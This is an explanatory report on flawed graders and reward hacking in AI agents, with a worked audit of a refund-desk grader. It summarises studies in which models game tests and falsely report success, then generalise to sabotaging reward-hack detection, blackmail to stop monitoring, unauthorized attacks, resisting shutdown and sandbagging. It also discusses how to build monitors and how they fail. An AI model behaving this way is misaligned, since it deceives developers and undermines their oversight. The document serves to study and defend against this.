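Evan Chen, a math olympiad coach who writes as vEnhance, calls a rubric exploitable if knowing it encourages contestants to do something other than solve problems. Applying this test requires no data. In *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024), he says he is comfortable publishing the full rubrics for USEMO, a contest he runs, but would hesitate to publish recent ones from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

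An IMO problem is worth 7 points, and rubrics differ in how they award partial credit. Under older rubrics, a contestant who solved either half of a two-part problem might get 2 points, while solving both halves earned all 7. Chen complains that newer rubrics often split the 7 points among parts of the solution and add them up. Suppose the easy half of each problem is now worth 3 points. A contestant who solves the easy halves of three problems gets 9 points, more than the 7 for solving one whole problem. Under the older rule, the same contestant would get 6. A coach who saw the new rubric would have to teach students to hunt for easy parts, which Chen doesn't want to do.

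Keeping a rubric secret gives little protection, because contestants can learn a marker's habits from past contests. Chen thinks that seeing 100 rubrics by the same person is as good as knowing the next one. Similarly, developers who submit version after version to the same grader learn which changes raise the score, even if they never read its code.

An evaluator can apply this test by imagining that the agent's instructions include the scoring rule but not the answers to individual tasks. At the refund desk, that rule would be "Your score depends only on whether the refund database is correct." The shop would not want its agent to read that, which is a good sign that the score leaves out something important. A stated penalty for wrong answers passes the test, because a model that knows the rule abstains when the evaluator wants it to.

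The evaluator can also test whether the rubric is exploitable by giving one group of agents the usual instructions and another group the same instructions plus the scoring rule. People then rate the results without knowing which group produced them. If knowing the rule raises the score but not the human ratings, the rubric is exploitable.

Partial credit is sometimes reasonable. Even Chen grudgingly accepts some easy points on the first and fourth problems so that beginners aren't discouraged. The gates described in the previous section also make a rubric harder to exploit, because easy points can't make up for an essential error.

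### Every grader teaches something unwanted

Any finite grader leaves something out, so this exercise will find a fault in every one. Adding checks doesn't end the problem, because a lazier system can always satisfy the new checks and nothing else. But a shop without a grader still has to choose between prompts, and relying on its manager's impressions would teach habits too. It is more useful to compare the harm a habit does, multiplied by how often it appears, with the value of what the score gets right.

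Suppose that choosing by the database score leads to five more correct refunds per 100 customers, but three more customers get a false reason for a refusal. If a false reason does as much damage as a missed refund, the shop gains the equivalent of two correct refunds per 100 customers, but if it does twice as much damage, the shop loses the equivalent of one. The shop may not know these numbers precisely, but it can sample conversations to estimate how often each outcome happens and ask the people who handle complaints how much damage each does.

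A habit that rarely causes harm can still hurt many people when a model is widely used. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. A habit that seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them would affect 5,000 people every week, yet an ordinary trial would be too small to measure it reliably. Evaluators should test directly for habits that could cause rare, severe harms instead of waiting for them to appear in an average.

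The amount of optimization also matters. A grader with a known weakness may be good enough to choose between two prompts but not to serve as a training reward, just as the grader in the table above helped with two answers and failed with 50. Developers can limit the damage by using such a grader only to catch sudden drops in quality, or by stopping when the second measure begins to fall. The refund desk calculation also assumes that the agent's bad habit stays at the refund desk. That is less certain if the shop trains a model on the score than if it only uses the score to pick a prompt.

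## Do habits learned from flawed graders spread?

If the shop picks a prompt that makes its agent curt, it can end the harm by deleting the prompt. Training changes the model itself, and the model may later do other work. A model that has learned only to stay silent on one refund test would do little damage elsewhere, but if it has learned to satisfy whatever check it faces at the expense of the person it works for, it would take that habit into every job. Researchers call the underlying behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a gap between what the grader rewards and what its designer intended.

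### How reward strengthens a shortcut

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. In its simplest form,

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard repair. Seven are honest and fail, and the eighth takes a shortcut and passes. If a pass earns 1 point and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.125, so the shortcut has an advantage of 0.875 and each honest attempt has an advantage of −0.125. Training then makes the shortcut more likely and the honest attempts less likely, even if one of them was nearly right. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) points out that the advantages fall to about zero once every attempt earns the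 same reward. If every attempt uses the shortcut and passes, training on that task stops changing the model, so it won't remove the habit.

The reward doesn't determine what general lesson the model learns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both habits earn the same reward as long as the coin stays there. Similarly, a model that takes a shortcut in a coding test may have learned a trick for one grader, a preference for passing tests rather than doing the work, or a general willingness to break rules. To find out which, researchers have to test the model on other tasks.

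### Anthropic's experiment on production tasks

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested whether habits learned from flawed graders spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either by training it on invented documents or by describing the methods in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks where the cheating worked.

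The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Its behaviour on unrelated tests worsened at about the time it began cheating. Roughly half of its responses to simple questions about its goals contained reasoning about hiding harmful goals behind a friendly answer. As a coding agent on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of runs by weakening code meant to detect reward hacking. It also cooperated with malicious users. The training had not rewarded any of these other behaviours.

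Ordinary chat-based safety training only partly corrected this. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only chats would have thought the problem was solved. Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. The last reduced the misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of its training attempts.

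Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result outside Anthropic with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the available shortcuts in its instructions. In one of their test scenarios, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague to gain influence. Misbehaviour rose as the model began to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

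### School of Reward Hacks

A model can pick up similar habits by imitation. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) wrote more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the stated grading method on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on these examples using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers without any reward.

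After fine-tuning, the models gamed graders in new settings. When they could choose a grader, they tended to pick a less knowledgeable one, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high rewards. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in unrelated ways. It wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship, gave users dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down.

The model can't have learned the harmful behaviour directly from the examples, since gaming the grade of a poem hurts nobody. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, note that fine-tuning on a control set of similar examples without the gaming did not cause broad misbehaviour. But imitating a thousand bad examples in a row is unlike ordinary training, which mixes many kinds of task and rewards a shortcut only after the model has found it.

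### What happens when instructions permit the shortcut

Inoculation prompting means telling a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable, or even asking for it. The developer removes this instruction before using the model. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) prints several versions of the instruction. One asks the model to reward hack because this will help developers find faults in their tests. Another, included for comparison, warns that only dangerously misaligned AIs would reward hack.

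Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model carried both of these harmless habits over to other topics. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on the *School of Reward Hacks* data and two other datasets that cause broad misbehaviour. In all three cases the broad misbehaviour fell substantially, while the model still learned the narrow habit in the data. Their explanation is that training changes a model less when the example is one it was already likely to produce. A model told to speak Spanish is already likely to answer in Spanish, so it can fit the data without learning to speak Spanish when it isn't told to.

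This suggests why cheating spreads. A model that cheats without permission is breaking its instructions and doing something that most of its training text describes as wrong. One way to fit that behaviour is to become the sort of assistant that does forbidden things. If the instructions allow cheating, the model is following them when it cheats, so it can learn to cheat without becoming that sort of assistant.

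In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) describe the method as changing the training instructions to match a flawed grader that is too difficult to fix. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model entirely on programs that passed the visible test but didn't solve the general problem. When the training instructions asked for such programs, the resulting model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than one trained without those instructions. Unrelated instructions worked much worse.

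The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter a great deal. In an experiment on sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation was much less effective when they replaced "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Jose and Stastny found that inoculation reduced Llama's misbehaviour to about the level of models that never cheated, but they cite an earlier replication that found no measurable benefit on other models.

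They also tested whether a model could learn in advance that cheating is acceptable. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then defended this view, even in debates, and approved of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it misbehaved more than cheating models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. A developer therefore can't predict the effects of training on a shortcut by asking the model what it thinks of shortcuts.

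### Tasks that only cheating can pass

It is hard to compare how often models cheat when cheating and honest success both produce a pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made honest success impossible. They changed the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and told the agents to prioritize the specification and leave the tests alone. The pass rate on these tasks is therefore the cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

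One version of each task changes a single expected value, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The researchers made 349 tasks of each version from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. To check the SWE-bench versions, they confirmed that the original repair and an empty one both failed.

On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. Some of these passes may not be cheating, because an agent that follows a changed test on a detail the instructions leave open hasn't violated the specification. The version with contradictory tests gives firmer evidence because no straightforward program can satisfy both tests. On that version, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with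 one changed value, GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time.

Instructions made a large difference. The strictest wording told agents to stop and report a flawed test. In a separate experiment, agents could also end the attempt by asking for human help. All of the following rates are for tasks with contradictory tests:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
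| Stricter wording, LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter wording, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter wording, SWE-bench | Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for help, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for help, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to ask for help reduced cheating much less for Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks.

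### Rates in 2026

ImpossibleBench measures how finished models behave but doesn't show how they came to behave that way. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for an effect of training. They built eight settings, five of which did not involve coding, where a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one of the five, a sales agent had too few valid sales to meet its quota and could reach it only by recording an invalid one.

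The study compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model exploited the settings more often, with a relative increase of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings but only 43% in the others. Since much of this training uses mathematics and code, the habit seems to spread beyond the tasks where models learn it, but in a weaker form. Part of the increase may reflect skill, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them.

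Companies now report similar tests in the system cards that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of impossible tasks on which each model cheated:

| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
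| Computer use, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every condition. Opus 4.6 cheated more on computer tasks when told not to, so a developer can't assume a warning will help.

After its models attacked another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also says the results should be considered alongside evidence that the model can recognize when it is being tested.

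Anthropic's simulated replay of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 has the same problem. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at what the company called "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better in a real one, but the test can't show whether they would.

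These rates can't be combined into one trend because the tasks, instructions and definitions of cheating differ, and the companies tested their own models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives one researcher's impression that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 behave worse in practice than a reader of their system cards would expect. This impression is weaker evidence than a measured rate, but it comes from ordinary work rather than a constructed test.

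### How far the habit reaches

The experiment closest to full-scale training produced mixed evidence on whether these habits spread. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run without Anthropic's usual efforts to prevent reward hacking.

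The model, called Hacker-Opus, went far beyond the cheating it had practised. In simulated security tests, it attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks. A third model, trained for equally long with sound graders, would strengthen the comparison, because long training alone might change a model's behaviour.

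Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and misbehaviour would earn nothing. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found sabotage, so the results conflict on whether the habit extends to situations where the model has no score to gain. Attempts to reproduce the 2025 result on open models have also had mixed results, and some have produced frequent cheating with little other misbehaviour.

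The way researchers measure misbehaviour may explain some of the disagreement. Jose and Stastny's score averages ten parts, all judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. One part is whether the model did anything "disappointing or unwanted", which includes much milder conduct than blackmail. The score is therefore subject to the weaknesses of language-model judges described earlier, and it depends on which behaviours the researchers included.

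How the model learns about the shortcuts could matter too. MacDiarmid and colleagues described shortcuts to their models, as did Jose and Stastny, and this may have made the models more likely to see their own behavior as cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) adds that large experiments on reward hacking do not establish whether reinforcement learning creates the habit or brings out one the model had already learned from text and examples.

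The evidence that cheating spreads to other tasks where a model can raise a score is therefore stronger than the evidence that cheating makes a model malicious in general. The first finding is already serious for anyone who uses agents, because much of an agent's work has a visible measure of success, such as a passing test or a closed support ticket.

### A grader for training and a grader for reporting

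When an evaluator uses a grader only to report a score, a rare shortcut does limited damage. The unearned passes that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified, for example, would raise the models' average score by at most 0.3 points. If the evaluator later finds the fault, they can correct the grader and regrade the saved attempts.

A rare shortcut becomes common during training. In Jose and Stastny's cheating runs, the cheating rate reached nearly 100% within 24 training steps, although the instructions had pointed out the shortcuts. A false-pass rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of the rate afterwards, and developers have to measure it repeatedly on the model's latest attempts. Repairing the grader stops it from rewarding the shortcut but doesn't undo what the model has learned. The safest remedy is to return to a copy of the model saved before the cheating began.

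Penalizing detected cheating only partly solves the problem. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in transcripts, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. If a developer penalized only the detected cases, undetected cheating would still earn full reward, and training could favour cheating that is harder to detect.

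A shop that wants to train on the refund desk score should therefore first add checks on what the agent tells customers. If it can't, it could state in the training instructions that the score depends only on the database. The agent would then be following instructions when it ignores the customer, which may keep the habit from spreading, but it still wouldn't learn to explain a refusal. Before giving the trained model other work, the shop should test it both in chats and as an agent, on tasks with and without a visible score.

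## Running the whole checklist on one grader

A full audit should run the cheapest checks first. This saves money, and it also saves repeated work, because every repair to a grader changes s and f. A team that validates its language-model judge and then rewrites the criteria has to validate the judge again. The table lists the checks roughly in order of cost:

| Question | Test to run | Evidence that counts | What a failure calls for |
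|---|---|---|---|
| Can the task be done, and does the grader accept it? | Run the reference solution, then a correct solution built differently | Both pass in the real environment | Repair the test or the instructions; remove the task if nobody can complete it |
| Does doing nothing earn credit? | Submit an empty attempt at every task, then the same fixed decision every time | The pass rate for each kind of task | Require a positive sign of work, or report each kind of task separately |
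| Does bad work earn credit? | Submit solutions with one planted defect each | The share caught for each kind of defect | Add a check and rerun the correct solutions, or leave that defect out of the claim |
| Can the agent find the answer or alter the score? | Search with the agent's permissions; edit a scoring file and submit unfinished work | The search finds no answer and the edit has no effect | Isolate the answers and the grader; withdraw scores from exposed runs |
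| Does a language-model judge agree with careful people? | Have two experts and the judge grade the same sample | Agreement on good work and on bad work, reported separately | Rewrite the criterion, replace the judge or use people |
| Did the agent deserve its passes and fails? | Read all the transcripts, or random samples of passes and fails | Counts of false passes and false fails | Repair the grader and regrade the saved attempts, or correct the score |
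| Does a pass mean what users need? | Have users rate passing and failing work without seeing the verdicts; read complaints | Users accept far more of the passing work | Add the missing criterion or narrow the claim |
| What habit would the score teach? | Describe the laziest system with a top score; follow a second measure as the score rises | The second measure rises too | Change the criterion, or stop using the score to select or train systems |

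Describing the laziest system takes only a few minutes, so a team can do it first. The last row can take months because it requires following a second measure. The UIUC Kang Lab splits several of these rows into smaller items, such as whether the evaluation clears leftover data between runs and whether it still works when an outside service fails.

### Auditing the refund desk

The shop's agent scored 62 on the 100 refund tasks. The audit concerns a score the shop has already reported, so the auditors leave the grader unchanged until they finish.

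The reference solutions all pass. A colleague who has read only the policy then works through 20 tasks by hand, and the grader rejects one of her correct refunds. The customer had paid partly with a gift card. The colleague returned each part to its source, as the policy allows, but the stored answer contains a single payment.

Doing nothing scores 40, and always paying the refund scores 60. The agent scores 62, passing 32 of the 60 tasks where a refund is due and 30 of the 40 where it isn't.

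The auditors next plant six kinds of defect, each in ten submissions. The database check catches every wrong amount, wrong order and duplicate refund. It misses every skipped identity check, every promised refund that never arrives and every invented reason for refusing. A pooled detection rate of 50% would hide this pattern. Ten submissions per kind would normally be weak evidence, but the grader's code compares amounts exactly, so a wrong amount will always fail.

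The search for leaks finds nothing. The order records contain no stored decision, and the grader reads the refund database directly. There is no language-model judge to validate yet.

Two people then read all 100 transcripts and agree on what each attempt deserved:

| | Refund due | No refund due | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Passed by the grader | 32 | 30 | 62 |
| False passes | 3 | 5 | 8 |
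| False fails | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Good work | 35 | 25 | 60 |

In the three false passes on the left, the agent paid without verifying the customer's identity. In three of the five on the right, it invented a reason, and in the other two it promised a refund that never came. In four of the false fails, the agent asked which of two orders the customer meant and got no answer. The other two false fails involve gift cards.

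The errors nearly cancel out in the total but not in the individual columns. The agent looks much better at refusing (75%) than at paying (53%) in the grader's figures, but the true figures are about 63% and 58%. A developer who trusted the grader would work on payments and ignore refusals, where one in six of the grader's passes is false.

The last two checks need little new work. The shop already knows that the database check covers only 30 of its last 100 complaints, and that the agent that gets a top score with the least effort never writes to customers.

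### Correcting the score, and when the correction fails

In this agent's transcripts, the grader passed 54 of the 60 good attempts, so s = 0.90, and 8 of the 40 bad ones, so f = 0.20. The correction formula from the first section, p = (q − f) / (s − f), then gives (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60, which is the share of good attempts the readers had already counted.

The formula becomes useful when the shop fixes a small fault in the agent and the next version scores 69%. The shop can then estimate the true rate as (0.69 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 70%, without reading another 100 transcripts. This estimate is less precise than the raw score because dividing by 0.70 magnifies the score's sampling error, and the estimates of s and f add errors of their own. If the attempts are independent, the margin of error is about 9 points either way for the raw 69% and about 16 for the corrected 70%.

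The estimate also assumes that the new version makes the same kinds of mistake as the old one. The one-line prompt described earlier, which raised the score from 62 to 65, breaks this assumption. Suppose the curt agent handles the 60 refund tasks exactly as before but gives no reason in any of its 40 refusals, and the grader passes 33 of them. The correction gives (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 64%, an apparent improvement of four points. But none of the refusals is good work any more, so only 35 of the 100 attempts are good. The grader now passes 36 of the 65 bad attempts, so f has risen from 0.20 to 0.55 even though the grader hasn't changed.

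Real systems can differ by this much on the same tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues found no traceable computation behind the agent's answer in 1 of 22 passes for Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who applied Opus 5's rate to GPT-5.6 Sol would have expected about one such pass instead of ten.

### A new grader for the refund desk

The audit found six faults that the shop can repair:

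| Fault | Repair | What the agent must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Silence passes every refusal | The reply must state the decision and give a reason found in the policy | Explain why it refused |
| Unverified refunds pass | The tool log must show an identity check before any payment | Verify the customer first |
| False promises pass | Code compares amounts and dates in the reply with the policy and the records | Tell the customer what will really happen |
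| A clarifying question leads to a fail | The simulated customer can answer it | Ask when the request is unclear |
| Split payments fail | The grader accepts any split that the policy allows | Return the right total |
| Always paying earns 60 | Each refund case has a twin in which one changed fact makes a refund wrong, and only a correct pair earns credit | Apply the policy |

The identity check and the amount are gates, so a good explanation can't make up for failing either. A language model judges whether the stated reason is in the policy and fits the case, and it may answer "unknown". Code checks everything else. The shop can test the model on transcripts already graded by hand, but only 15 of those are bad attempts at a refusal, so the shop also needs refusals with planted errors.

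Agents that do nothing or always pay now score zero. The curt agent also scores zero, because every pair contains a refusal that it fails to explain. The original agent's score will fall too, to about 37% (0.58 × 0.63) if its successes on the two halves of a pair are independent. The shop shouldn't compare this with the old score of 62, because passing both halves of a pair is harder than passing a single case.

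An agent that did the minimum needed for a perfect score would verify the customer, apply the policy, pay the right amount and paste in the relevant clause. Most customers would accept that, though some would find it cold. The new grader would also encourage needless questions, because it doesn't penalize them. The shop can report messages per conversation beside the score, but it still needs someone to read 50 real conversations a month. With these changes, it could claim that its agent makes the right decision and gives a true reason in a stated share of test cases, but not yet that customers are satisfied.

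### What checklists have achieved

The best-documented results come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Besides the validity flaws described earlier, Zhu and colleagues found no acknowledgment of design weaknesses in eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed.

Most of the faults they measured inflated scores, but one lowered them. In OSWorld's Chrome section, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because the live websites they used had changed since the benchmark's release. The researchers estimated that this lowered the leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. Because 28% of the tasks were broken, that figure looks like an upper limit, exact only if the agent could have passed all 13.

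The checklist also led to repairs that reduced the overestimate of agents' performance on CVE-Bench by 33 percentage points. Security experts confirmed this result. Nearly all of the reduction seems to come from replacing the search for the word SLEEP, which had accounted for 32.5 points. On this benchmark, one item about the state check therefore contributed more to the reduction than the rest of the checklist combined.

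Publishing a checklist doesn't fix other people's benchmarks. In April 2026, the year after the checklist appeared, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported an early result from the team behind BenchJack. The team's program scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. Zhu and colleagues had assessed both GAIA and OSWorld. Hao Wang, who led the Berkeley work, told Buntz that many agent benchmarks skip the design stages used for ordinary software.

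Rebuilding the evaluation can help more than listing its faults. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked agents to improve published scientific models. In a pilot on 12 tasks with the original code, they found severe gaming on five, including agents that reported results on only a favourable part of the test data or wrote the final outputs directly into the program. The researchers then fixed the data splits, kept the test data away from the agent, and had a second agent do the scoring and a third check for misconduct. The third agent flagged no runs in the main study of 25 tasks.

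An auditor that flags nothing may be missing cheats, so the researchers also gave auditors from three model families the known cheats from the pilot. The auditors caught all of them, and people agreed with their verdicts on a sample of clean runs. This is good evidence that the redesign worked, though the main study used different tasks, and new kinds of cheating might be harder to detect.

### When people only tick the boxes

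Zhu and colleagues give a benchmark one point for each item it satisfies and average the points within each part of the checklist. The average is a convenient summary but a poor guide to whether a score can be trusted. The task-validity part has ten items, so a benchmark that failed only the item on isolating the agent from the answers would earn nine points out of ten. Yet that fault alone let an agent score 100% on SWE-Lancer without doing any of the jobs.

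Even a truthful "yes" to a checklist item doesn't always show that a grader can be trusted. SWE-bench Verified could meet the items on human review and solvability despite its many unfair tests, and SWE-Lancer's developers might reasonably have counted the password on their tests as protection.

Evaluators can make it harder to tick boxes without thinking by replacing each "yes" with a record of what they tried and what happened. For the third row of the table above, the refund desk's record would be "six kinds of defect, ten submissions each, three kinds caught every time and three never". A reader who disagrees with the auditors' judgment can then see which defects they left out. The record takes longer to write, and small teams may have time for only the first few rows. They could still publish the score but claim only what those rows support.

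### Checking a score after the event

A buyer usually can't redesign a benchmark but may be able to inspect the runs behind a score. The "trust layer" of Sediqin and colleagues is designed for this case. It doesn't change the recorded score, but applies the four conditions described earlier, which concern the grader's verdict, the origin of the answer, the agent's final report and the stability of the result. To find the origin, a program traces each value in the answer to a command the agent ran, a file it read or text it typed by hand. A correct value that appears in none of the agent's sources or computations is suspicious.

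Language models help to label the evidence, with a majority of three votes, but fixed rules produce every verdict. A pass counts as trusted only if it meets all four conditions, so a stable result can't compensate for an invented answer. The table breaks down the 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam by model. One pass can fail several checks:

| Model | Passes | Verdict not confirmed | Answer not shown to be earned | False report | Unstable | Trusted |
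|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 7 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The table has too few passes per model to rank the models, but it does show that they fail for different reasons. On Terminal-Bench, where instability was the main problem, 68 of the 180 passes changed between pass and fail over five runs. The two checks that use only fixed rules, rather than a language model's judgment, accounted for 77% of the rejected passes on Agents' Last Exam and 87% on Terminal-Bench.

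The researchers tested the tracing by inserting the reference answer into runs that it had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs when the inserted value had no source, but only 2 of 45 when a script had written the value. The tracing will therefore usually miss an invented number if the agent has a program print it. The stability check also gave different results between sets of repeats. Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25% of 87 tasks in one set, and on 46% of a 50-task subset in another.

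The trust layer also uses the benchmark's criterion for a pass. At the refund desk, rerunning the database check would confirm all 62 passes, including the eight false ones. The check on final reports might catch the two broken promises, but the method has no step that would compare an invented refusal reason with the shop's policy. A buyer can use the trust layer to find out whether an agent earned its score under the existing rules, but still has to judge whether those rules are good.

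### False alarms when cheating is rare

Reading transcripts is the slowest routine part of an audit, so evaluators increasingly give it to language models. In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that models catch about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raise three false alarms for every two real catches.

The report is based on *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), which reran an experiment by METR (2025) that asked models to detect misbehaviour in transcripts people had already labelled. METR's best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking, which means they rated a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one 96% of the time. Hall and Thompson added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs, the best auditors caught nearly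 all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but honest runs usually far outnumber dishonest ones. Take 10,000 transcripts and an auditor that flags 98% of the cheating runs and 5% of the honest ones:

| Share of runs with cheating | Cheats caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
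| 20% | 1,960 | 400 | 83% |
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 0.3% | 29 | 499 | 6% |

The lower two rates are realistic. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overselling of success in around 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about as many. CAISI found unearned passes in about 0.3% of SWE-bench Verified transcripts. OpenTools' ratio of three false alarms to two catches would correspond to cheating in about 3% of runs, given the catch and false-alarm rates used here.

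These alarms are manageable if people check them. In the middle row, the auditor flags 686 of the 10,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, reading those takes about 114 hours, while reading all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700. False alarms do more harm when a flag changes the score automatically. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Artificial Analysis has given zero to flagged Terminal-Bench attempts in its Coding Agent Index since August 2026. If an auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate flagged the attempts and nobody reviewed the flags, an honest agent with a score of 60% would lose about 3 points. That loss could easily exceed the points that cheating had added to its rivals' scores.

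Hall and Thompson conclude that model auditors are not yet suitable where missing a case would be serious, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The correction formula supports the second use, but when cheating is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate f changes the estimate by a large factor. With 6.86% of transcripts flagged and f at 5%, the estimated rate of cheating is (0.0686 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05), or 2%. If f is really 4%, the estimate should be 3%, and if it is 6%, just under 1%. Evaluators therefore need to measure f on honest transcripts from the same test.

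The wording of the auditor's task also affects f. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, asks for the percent probability that a user would want the transcript flagged, so an evaluator can raise the threshold when reviewers are scarce. But its definition of reward hacking includes sycophancy and sandbagging as well as tampering, so an evaluator who cares only about unearned passes would count some of the resulting flags as false alarms.

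Some models can't be used as auditors because they refuse the task, as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 did when asked to review the logs in Hall and Thompson's study. Others are too trusting. When METR used models to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

False alarms matter less when the auditor is looking for faults in the benchmark, because a person can confirm a fault once and the fix applies to every later run. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the developers of Docent, a transcript-analysis tool, used it to find several unsolvable problems in benchmarks.

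### Can a flawed score still rank systems correctly?

Many leaderboard users want to know only which system is better. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has studied why benchmarks have driven progress despite their faults. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". One well-known example is ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures. Zhu and colleagues mention that it had wrong labels, yet in 2012 it revealed the large lead of a neural network that started the current era of AI research.

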